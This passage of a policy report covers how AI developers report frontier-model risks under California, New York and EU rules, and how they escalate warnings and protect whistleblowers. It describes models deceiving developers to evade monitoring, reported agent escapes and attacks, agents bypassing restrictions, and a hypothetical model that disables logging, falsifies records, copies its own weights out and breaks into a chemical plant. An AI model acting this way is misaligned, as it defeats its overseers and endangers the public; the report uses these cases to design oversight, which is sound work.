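Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for development or evaluation. A model used only by the company's staff therefore needs no public report. Instead, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of the risk, which both laws exempt from public records requests. In California, developers submit these summaries through an online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If a developer never releases a model, the public may learn about it only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

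The summary covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither law specifies what an assessment must contain, and Delaney and colleagues point out that there is no minimum standard for the developer's safety plan either. A brief summary of a weak assessment could be enough to comply, as long as the developer follows its own framework and doesn't make materially false or misleading statements.

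The EU AI Act does not say explicitly whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally, but the EU's Code of Practice counts the company's own use as "use" and requires protection against insiders and against models copying their own weights out of the company's systems.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, suggests that a company run quick tests during development each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles and after each phase of post-training. The company would also test the model before giving it to new teams, granting it new tools or relying on it for significant internal operations.

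### Which incidents count

Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

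The last category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

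This definition is narrow. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not meet the first condition. Most of the failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify either. The agent that deleted other people's jobs injured nobody, and Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake. The bioweapon filters were off for eleven months, but the company found no concerning misuse.

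Deception is the only category that a developer can report before anyone has been harmed, so it matters most for internal monitoring. It is also the category most open to dispute, because someone must decide whether the deception shows a "materially increased" risk. A developer should write down examples of what qualifies beforehand. Otherwise, people who are under pressure and would prefer not to file a report will decide.

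### Dates, enforcement and federal override

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They must file a statement that identifies their main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The state office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so developers will need to check for new rules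 after January.

Under the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, the duties for providers of general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can fine those providers from 2 August 2026.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. But an executive order can't repeal state laws, so developers have to comply with them unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

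An earlier attempt in Congress to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is now the House bill closest to the single national standard that the tech industry wants. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would replace state rules in California, New York and Illinois with federal ones.

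On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline of a new version that would keep stricter state laws in force and expand incident reporting. The other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

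Since the rules may change, a developer should keep one detailed internal record of each risk and incident and prepare every regulator's report from it. A new law would then change the forms and deadlines but not the record. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents, but New York would still require a copy of each federal report when the developer files it.

### What goes into a risk report

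No single law prescribes everything a good risk report needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists contents the company has promised to include, and Delaney and colleagues recommend others. As GovAI points out, Anthropic's reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, so readers need enough detail to test the reasoning.

A report should begin with its scope and coverage date, the last day for which it is meant to be complete. Anthropic allows up to 30 days between that date and publication, which leaves time to check facts. If the next report comes six months later, the information in the current one will by then be up to about seven months old. The report should therefore name the models it covers and any newer ones already in use.

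The next part describes the threats and how the company chose them. Delaney and colleagues focus on deliberate misbehaviour by models and on malicious insiders. They leave out errors a model makes because a task is too hard for it, much as Anthropic's August report left out honest mistakes. A developer that uses their guide as a template should add a section on accidents.

For each threat, the report gives the evidence about what the models can do and how they behave. A technical annex should include the prompts, the tools available to the model and the scoring rules, so that others can repeat the tests. A company can reuse an expensive evaluation if it is recent and still valid. It should treat a test score as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does, because users may find better ways to draw them out.

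The section on safeguards should describe what was running on the coverage date and keep planned improvements separate. "We use classifiers to block bioweapon requests" would have been true of Anthropic in February 2026, but it would have omitted the contractors whose traffic bypassed the classifiers. A more useful version would give the share of traffic that the classifiers covered, and how and when the company checked that figure. Anthropic promises to keep its later practice in line with its descriptions or to report noteworthy differences.

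A developer should report both the absolute risk, meaning all the risk left after its safeguards, and the risk that internal use of a model adds to that from AI systems already public. Anthropic's policy requires an estimate of absolute risk, while Delaney and colleagues would accept an argument that the added risk is small. Added risk is easier to estimate and more relevant to the decision about one model, but reporting it alone can hide a steady increase. Suppose each new internal model is 10% riskier than the best public one, and the company then releases it. After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, since 1.1^8 is about 2.1, but no report showed a rise of more than 10%.

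Anthropic also promises to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If part of its argument is that competitors pose the risk anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs.

Delaney and colleagues want every report to include the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion. If a developer argues that its models are safe because it has seen no sabotage, the obvious counterargument is that its monitor reads only 0.2% of some traffic. The report's writers should answer this directly, or lower their confidence if they can't. It makes sense to ask a colleague who disagrees with the conclusion to write the counterargument, because the report's writers tend to pick one they can easily answer.

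Developers should also state how uncertain they are, and give a range where they can. "We think the chance of this is between 0.1% and 2%, mainly because we don't know how well the monitor recognises subtle sabotage" is more useful than "the risk is low" because it identifies the research that would narrow the range. Uncertainty can also affect decisions. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

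If a report omits a standard kind of evidence, it should explain why. METR explained that it left some sabotage tests out of its assessment of GPT-5 because the model's ability to act independently was too limited for the tests to matter. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a test was unnecessary, forgotten, or left out because the company disliked the result.

California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and to give all of its unredacted reports to at least 200 employees.

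In a good redaction note, the company would also explain whether the missing text strengthens or weakens its conclusions. For example, it could write, "We removed two paragraphs on how our monitor selects traffic, because an attacker could use them. The removed text makes us less confident in the monitor." Delaney and colleagues add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the published version.

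The last part covers what has changed since the previous report. Anthropic's list includes safeguards that lapsed or changed, safety goals it missed, and decisions to use riskier models internally between reports. Anthropic also promises to consider whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. Developers should show each indicator next to its previous value and point out any change in how they measured it.

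### How Anthropic and OpenAI design their reports

Anthropic's main report covers the whole company, while OpenAI reports on each model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular timing | A new report every three to six months | A decision every six months on whether to update the report, for its most capable models |
| Extra reports | When it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier | When it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
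| Internal models | Those with significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets round oversight |
| Legal role | A voluntary policy, with separate documents for legal duties that go beyond it | Its official framework under California law and the EU Code |

A company-wide report is better for describing safeguards that many models share. If one monitor watches five models, a weakness in it affects all five, and the combined risk may be hard to see in five separate reports. A report on a single model is easier to match to a release decision and to the EU's requirements. Both companies also publish system cards when they release models, so neither relies on only one type of report.

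The difference is greatest for a powerful model that stays inside the company. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model posed significantly higher risks. If this rule had applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had made that determination on the first day of internal use, the analysis would have been due on 26 March 2026, which was 12 days before the company announced the model. But a slow assessment would delay the report, because the 30 days begin only once Anthropic makes the determination.

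OpenAI's framework contains no comparable commitment about unreleased models. Its update rule applies to models subject to the EU AI Act. California's law requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and gives a model getting round oversight as one example. OpenAI's wording on internal use follows only that example. However, OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond its legal duties, so the narrow wording doesn't show that the company ignores other internal risks.

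An employee could misuse an unreleased model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, but neither company's rules for internal models clearly require a report on that risk before release. Anthropic's triggers for internal models mention misalignment and automated research but not these weapons.

OpenAI's six-month check also has three exceptions. The company won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. In METR's version, the first exception applies only if the model's behaviour and access haven't changed either. This is stricter, because a model can gain access to new systems without becoming more capable. OpenAI partly makes up for the difference, though, by listing riskier integration of the model into its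 own systems as a separate reason to update a report.

The exception for planned releases could delay reviews. Suppose a check is due on 1 March and OpenAI skips it because it plans to release a better model on 25 March. If the release then slips to June, the old report could go nine months without a review. A developer should let this exception expire on the planned release date.

How often a company should report depends partly on how long good testing takes. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Fixed dates still help catch gradual change, but running a full set of new tests every quarter may produce worse evidence than testing less often.

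### Deciding when to update a report

Delaney and colleagues propose a rule that combines fixed dates with responses to events. It is a recommendation, stricter than the state laws, and it consists of three questions:

1. Is the system in scope? It is if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released. The model may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
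2. Has the previous safety case failed? The answer is yes if there isn't one, if the model's means, motive or opportunity to cause harm has increased, or if a significant and unforeseen incident has occurred. The developer then has 14 days to send the regulator an update. It reviews everything if the safety case has largely failed, or only the affected parts if the failure is partial.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends a quarterly report, which can largely repeat the previous one if little has changed.

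If the system is not in scope, the developer can stop after the first question. Otherwise, the quarterly report covers small changes that would not individually trigger an update but can add up to a large one.

In a hypothetical case, a large developer in California and New York builds a model called Kestrel. The developer has agreed with both states to send its summaries at the end of each quarter.

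| Date in 2027 | What happens | Recommended rule | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Staff start using Kestrel, which is more capable than any model the company has released | Full report by 25 January | No immediate report |
| 15 February | Kestrel gets a slightly better search tool | Mention it in the next quarterly report | No immediate report |
| 8 March | Kestrel can start jobs on the main training cluster without approval | Update on access and safeguards by 22 March | No immediate report |
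| 31 March | The quarter ends | Nothing new | Summary of risk assessments to both states |
| 25 April | Three months have passed since the full report | Quarterly report | Nothing new |
| 17 May | The company releases Kestrel | Check whether the internal version is still riskier | Public report on or before this date |

State law could require more on some of these dates if the company had promised more in its own framework. Without such a promise, the states would first hear about Kestrel 79 days after staff began using it, compared with 14 days under the recommended rule.

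The company has 14 days to send the report, but it shouldn't use them to put off deciding whether Kestrel is safe. Delaney and colleagues want developers to argue that a substantially more capable model is safe whenever they start using such a model internally. The company should have most of that argument ready by 11 January and spend the two weeks checking and finishing the report.

The March update covers only Kestrel's new access and the safeguards around it, so the company should still send the quarterly report on 25 April. If the company counted the March update as its last report, it could delay the next full review until 22 June. It could also simplify its work by sending one report to everyone on 31 March.

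It is harder to judge whether the internal version of Kestrel stays in scope after the release in May. Kestrel is now public, so it is no longer more capable than anything the company has released. But the internal version can still start jobs on the training cluster, which no customer can do. None of the three examples of a riskier system covers this, but the internal version still meets the general test because it poses a higher risk, so the company should keep it in scope. The company should also keep a helpful-only version in scope, because it has fewer safeguards.

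### Meeting the deadlines after an incident

Suppose that on Wednesday 2 June 2027, a monitor flags a gap in the logs for the helpful-only version of Kestrel. An engineer assumes the logging system has a fault. At 2 p.m. on Friday, she discovers that the model has been turning off logging for some of its jobs and adding false entries to hide the gaps. The model was doing ordinary research at the time, and it used the gaps to copy its own weights to an unmonitored machine.

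The model has deceived its developer to evade monitoring, and a hidden copy of a model with few safeguards is good evidence of a higher catastrophic risk. The company should therefore treat this as a critical safety incident, even though nobody has been hurt.

At 8 p.m. on Saturday, investigators find that the copy has broken into a chemical plant's control system and could cause a toxic leak, so there is now an imminent danger to life.

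| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states, imminent danger | Saturday 5 June, 8 p.m. | Sunday 6 June, 8 p.m. | An authority that can respond, such as the police |
| New York, critical safety incident | Friday 4 June, 2 p.m. | Monday 7 June, 2 p.m. | Department of Financial Services office |
| California, critical safety incident | Friday 4 June | Saturday 19 June | Office of Emergency Services |
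| Recommended new safety case | Friday 4 June | Friday 18 June | Regulator |

If the company has signed the EU Code and this counts as a serious incident, it also has between 2 and 15 days to report the incident under the Code, depending on its severity. Until its lawyers have decided how severe the incident is, the company should work to the two-day limit.

The New York deadline is the easiest to get wrong. The 72 hours can begin when the company determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an internal committee formally classifies the incident on Wednesday 9 June, a company counting from that meeting would file by 12 June, five days later than if it had counted from the engineer's discovery. Using the earlier date is safer. The gap in the logs on 2 June was probably not enough to start the 72 hours, because logs often fail for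 harmless reasons. The company should record when staff learned each fact so that it can later explain its choice of date.

The emergency warning needs separate handling because it must go to an authority suited to the danger. Uploading a form to California's portal on Sunday might not be enough. Someone should call the plant and the local emergency services immediately rather than use the full 24 hours.

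The first written report can be short. Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The company could write: "On 4 June we found that an internal version of Kestrel had disabled logging and falsified records during research work. It copied its weights to an unmonitored machine. We do not yet know when this began or whether other copies exist." Both states let developers amend a report later, so the company doesn't need to know the cause before it files.

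In OpenAI's published process, staff detect and assess an incident, investigate and contain it, and then use what they learn to report it to the authorities within the required deadlines. If staff finished each step before starting the next, a difficult investigation could easily delay the report beyond 72 hours. One person should therefore start drafting the report as soon as an incident looks like it might need reporting, while others work on containing it.

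## Getting warnings to people who can act on them

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can start as soon as an engineer works out what a model has done, so the company has less time to report if the engineer's warning sits unread. Escalation rules need to cover who may raise a concern, who receives it, how soon that person must answer, who can stop the work in the meantime, and what happens if the concern is about the recipient.

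### Designing a route

Anyone who might notice a problem should be able to use the reporting route, including contractors, outside testers and strangers. OpenAI says it did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November 2026.

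A warning that has to pass through several managers can easily stop at one of them. If four managers each pass on 80% of the warnings they receive, only 41% will reach the top (0.8^4). Adding a second route that works 60% of the time raises this to 76%, provided the two routes fail independently, which they won't if both end with the same overworked executive.

People who receive a warning need a deadline for answering, even if the answer is only the name of the person investigating. If they miss it, the concern should go to the next person automatically. The engineer who counted nine bypassed restrictions on Tuesday evening had until Thursday morning, when wider use of the snapshot was due to begin. If her team lead had to answer by noon on Wednesday and the head of safety by 4 p.m., an executive would still have had the evening to decide. The team lead could order a rerun, but that wouldn't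 extend the deadline.

Stopping work should take less authority than restarting it. Suppose delaying an internal rollout by a day costs the company $200,000, and giving several hundred employees a dangerous model snapshot would cost it $20 million. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%. An engineer may still hesitate to call one, because she would be blamed for a false alarm and get little credit for a correct one. The company could let her pause the rollout for 24 hours, require an executive to lift or extend the pause, and promise not to penalise pauses made in good faith.

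A developer might start with something like this:

| Concern | First recipient | Time to answer | Who can pause the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is doing damage now | Security staff on call | 15 minutes | Anyone on call |
| A test result is past an agreed limit | Team lead, with a copy to someone outside the team | Half a day | The person who ran the test, for 24 hours |
| Someone may have broken the safety policy | The officer in charge of the policy, or another executive | Two working days | Either of them |
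| That officer may have broken it | A director from outside the management | Two working days | The board |
| The company's whole strategy is too dangerous | The chief executive and the board | A month, in writing | The board |

The person who receives a warning can have a conflict of interest even if nobody has accused them of anything. For example, a manager who approved a rollout will find it hard to judge fairly a complaint that the rollout was unsafe, so someone else should investigate it.

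### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receives reports that someone has broken the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The RSO also approves relevant training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and decides what its wording means. A complaint therefore reaches someone who knows the rules and can stop the work, but the RSO may have to investigate a decision they approved, under their own reading of the policy.

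Staff can therefore report a possible breach to someone else, either anonymously or under their own names. At least one of the available recipients must be an executive who does not report to the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one must be a board member. This is stricter than an earlier version of the policy, in which complaints about the RSO, then Jared Kaplan, went to Anthropic's president. That version is described in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary from the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for better reporting systems.

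But the scaling policy doesn't require the board member to be independent of management. It also has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to its separate reporting policy that added channels and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help people who have noticed something odd but aren't ready to accuse a colleague.

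Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document what it finds. The scaling policy doesn't define "promptly" as a number of days. Anthropic also promises to protect whoever made the report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

The board's quarterly updates cover all reports of possible noncompliance, including those that the company could not substantiate. If the company dismissed nine reports out of ten, the directors could ask why. The board gets prompt notice of a report only if the company has substantiated it and decided that it involves a material safety risk. If an engineer reports on 2 January that a safeguard is off and the investigation is slow, the board might not hear about it until 31 March. It would be safer to tell the board at once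 about any allegation that would be serious if true.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required it to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy doesn't list staff complaints among these subjects and requires the quarterly updates only for the board, so the trustees may have to ask about complaints themselves.

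At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each unredacted risk report, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions. Anthropic expects people who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important. They could also notice errors in the full report, but only if they happen to know about the fault it misses, such as the gap in the bioweapon classifiers in February.

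### When executives can't decide alone

Anthropic's executives can approve a risk report alone unless "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

| Matter | Who decides | When the board and Trust are involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report | Chief executive and RSO | Promptly after the decision |
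| Risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board and the Trust must both approve it | Before the decision takes effect |
| Change to the scaling policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO | The board consults the Trust first |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a risk report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Before the review; the company also consults the board |

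It makes sense to require more approval when a developer argues that its own model makes little difference, because every developer can use that argument at once. If five companies each decide this, all five models go ahead.

However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role". If the chief executive and the RSO judge this themselves, they can keep control of the decision by giving the argument less prominence in the report. One test, which someone other than the two executives should apply, would be to delete every reference to competitors and check whether the rest of the report still justifies going ahead.

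### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made public

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable. When OpenAI approves a model, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. A list of these conditions could be very useful for escalation. For example, if the reasons depend on a monitor catching most attempts to leave a sandbox, the staff who run that monitor would know to report a fall in its success rate.

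OpenAI has a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan for problems that are found through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. It sets out how staff should decide whether something is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The public outline of the plan gives no response times and doesn't specify how severe an incident must be to reach the board.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees material changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more detail about release decisions.

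OpenAI cancelled a model called Astra 6.1 because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. But an unreliable model is also a poor product, so this doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model were dangerous but commercially attractive.

Less is known about Google DeepMind. It has extended its safety framework to cover internal use, but it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without its executives' agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer. In December 2025 AIWI listed the company among those that had published none of their whistleblowing policy, or only fragments, so outsiders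 can't tell whether it has good rules.

The institute's panel of seven experts graded each company on governance and accountability. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. These grades partly reflect how much each company publishes.

### Whether executives should be able to overrule safety advisers

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Executives are under the most pressure to release a model when a competitor is about to release a better one, which is also when they are least likely to welcome cautious advice. If they can override the group, it protects the public only when they choose to follow its advice.

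There is still a reasonable case for leaving the decision with executives. They can weigh risks that a safety group may not see, such as the danger of delaying a model that fixes a security flaw in the current one. They also control the staff and money needed to make a model safer. Responsibility is clearer too, because two bodies that share a decision can blame each other for a bad result.

A veto might also achieve less than the institute hopes. If executives choose the group's members, they can pick people who rarely object. Members who fear for their jobs may also be less willing to veto a decision than to advise against it.

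These are good reasons for executives to make the first decision, but they don't justify letting executives overrule their advisers without anyone else knowing. A company could require an executive who rejects a safety recommendation to write down why, and let the board's safety committee read both views before the model goes into use. The executive could still pause a model immediately. This would delay the model's release by a day or two in the rare cases where executives and advisers disagree.

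Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness, because the chief executive and RSO can usually reject their colleagues' criticism of a risk report before the board sees it.

The timing of the advice also matters. The institute urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before many staff start using a model. A group that first considers a model shortly before release can't prevent harm during internal use, even if it has a veto.

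### What California law guarantees

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable way for certain employees to report concerns anonymously within the company. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules.

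Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

The monthly update fills a gap in Anthropic's scaling policy, which doesn't guarantee the reporter any updates. An anonymous reporter can receive updates through an outside system that passes messages in both directions without revealing who she is. Anthropic uses one called NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to AIWI. But anonymity has limits in a small team, because if only three people saw a test result, all three will be suspected of reporting it.

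SB 53 also bans retaliation, and this part applies to every frontier developer. A company may not use a policy or contract to stop a covered employee from taking such concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not punish her for doing so. She is protected if she has reasonable cause for her belief, even if she turns out to be wrong.

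If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

The law's main limit is that it protects only "covered employees", meaning people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the vetoed bill, SB 1047, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for the information it protected.

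Whistleblowers have some reason to be nervous about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Whistleblowers who had first reported internally accounted for 75% of successful cases in 2021 and 95% of documented retaliation cases. If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, those who did would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't ((95/75) ÷ (5/25) = 6.3). This estimate is rough because successful cases may not be typical. Part of the difference is also unavoidable, since a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about.

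Who receives a warning can also be a problem. OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint. Transformer calls this a major conflict of interest. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a row over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such disclosures.

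### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

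Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he found the company's safety efforts sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI with better-than-human abilities unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

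Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its policy couldn't have resolved this concern, because Anthropic could be moving too fast for Coxon without breaching the policy.

Coxon's view was already familiar inside the company. One colleague wrote in a staff group chat that he had said "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

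Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation, though it had recently said it was working to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Four days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must slow down improvements to their models. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX quickly supported the idea.

Within four days, a public resignation was followed by a result that private conversations had not achieved, but the resignation may not have caused it. Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down, and staff at several companies were urging their executives to pause that same week. The executives knew about the concern but had reasons not to act alone, including Chinese competition and the fear that an agreement between rivals would break antitrust law. A better internal route would not have removed either obstacle,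 but it could have required Anthropic's leaders to tell staff in writing what they planned to do and what was stopping them.

### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a company's reports. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew the rules and the evidence unusually well.

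In a resignation essay quoted by thezvi, Robinson argued that rules can't keep AI safe without a culture of caution. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. In three and a half years, he had not knowingly met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called Robinson's main criticism "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

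Robinson's account suggests that writing the reports gave him little power to change the work they described. A company could let the lead author of a risk report meet with the board after each major launch, without executives present. The author could tell the directors which claims the evidence could not support and which of the author's own objections the executives had rejected.

In California's lawsuit, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI needs better monitoring, but if they saw them and nobody acted, it needs a better escalation route.

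No court has tested these claims. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

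By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Over the summer, Balesni had been arguing against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from people. He raised the subject in a staff channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist and discussed a written proposal with a senior executive and a board member. He also shared a version of the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

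On 1 September a news site reported confidential details of OpenAI's Astra model. Investigators later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and the researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

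| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They violated clear policies on sensitive information | They had raised safety concerns and worked closely with outside groups |
| Explanation given | The breach went beyond what their open letter described | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled |
| Use of Signal | The company had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
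| Effect on other staff | OpenAI encourages criticism and forgives honest mistakes | Colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders |

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself.

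Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reports. On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needs to make sure its models can still be monitored.

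OpenAI has kept its evidence private, as employers usually do, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. It seems to have allowed at least some criticism, since Korbak had posted in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But a company can tolerate public criticism and still object to staff who help outsiders investigate it.

Balesni's warning reached a board member and a senior executive, so the internal route worked at least that far. SB 53 might protect those conversations if he had reasonable cause to believe the designs posed a specific and substantial danger. It would not protect what he or Korbak told METR or Redwood, because the law's list of recipients doesn't include outside safety groups.

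Staff who work with outside investigators need written rules about what they may share, who can approve an exception and which messaging apps they may use. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a good model for the rules on sharing. Anthropic employees should share information with METR unless it falls into certain categories, such as model architectures. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind.

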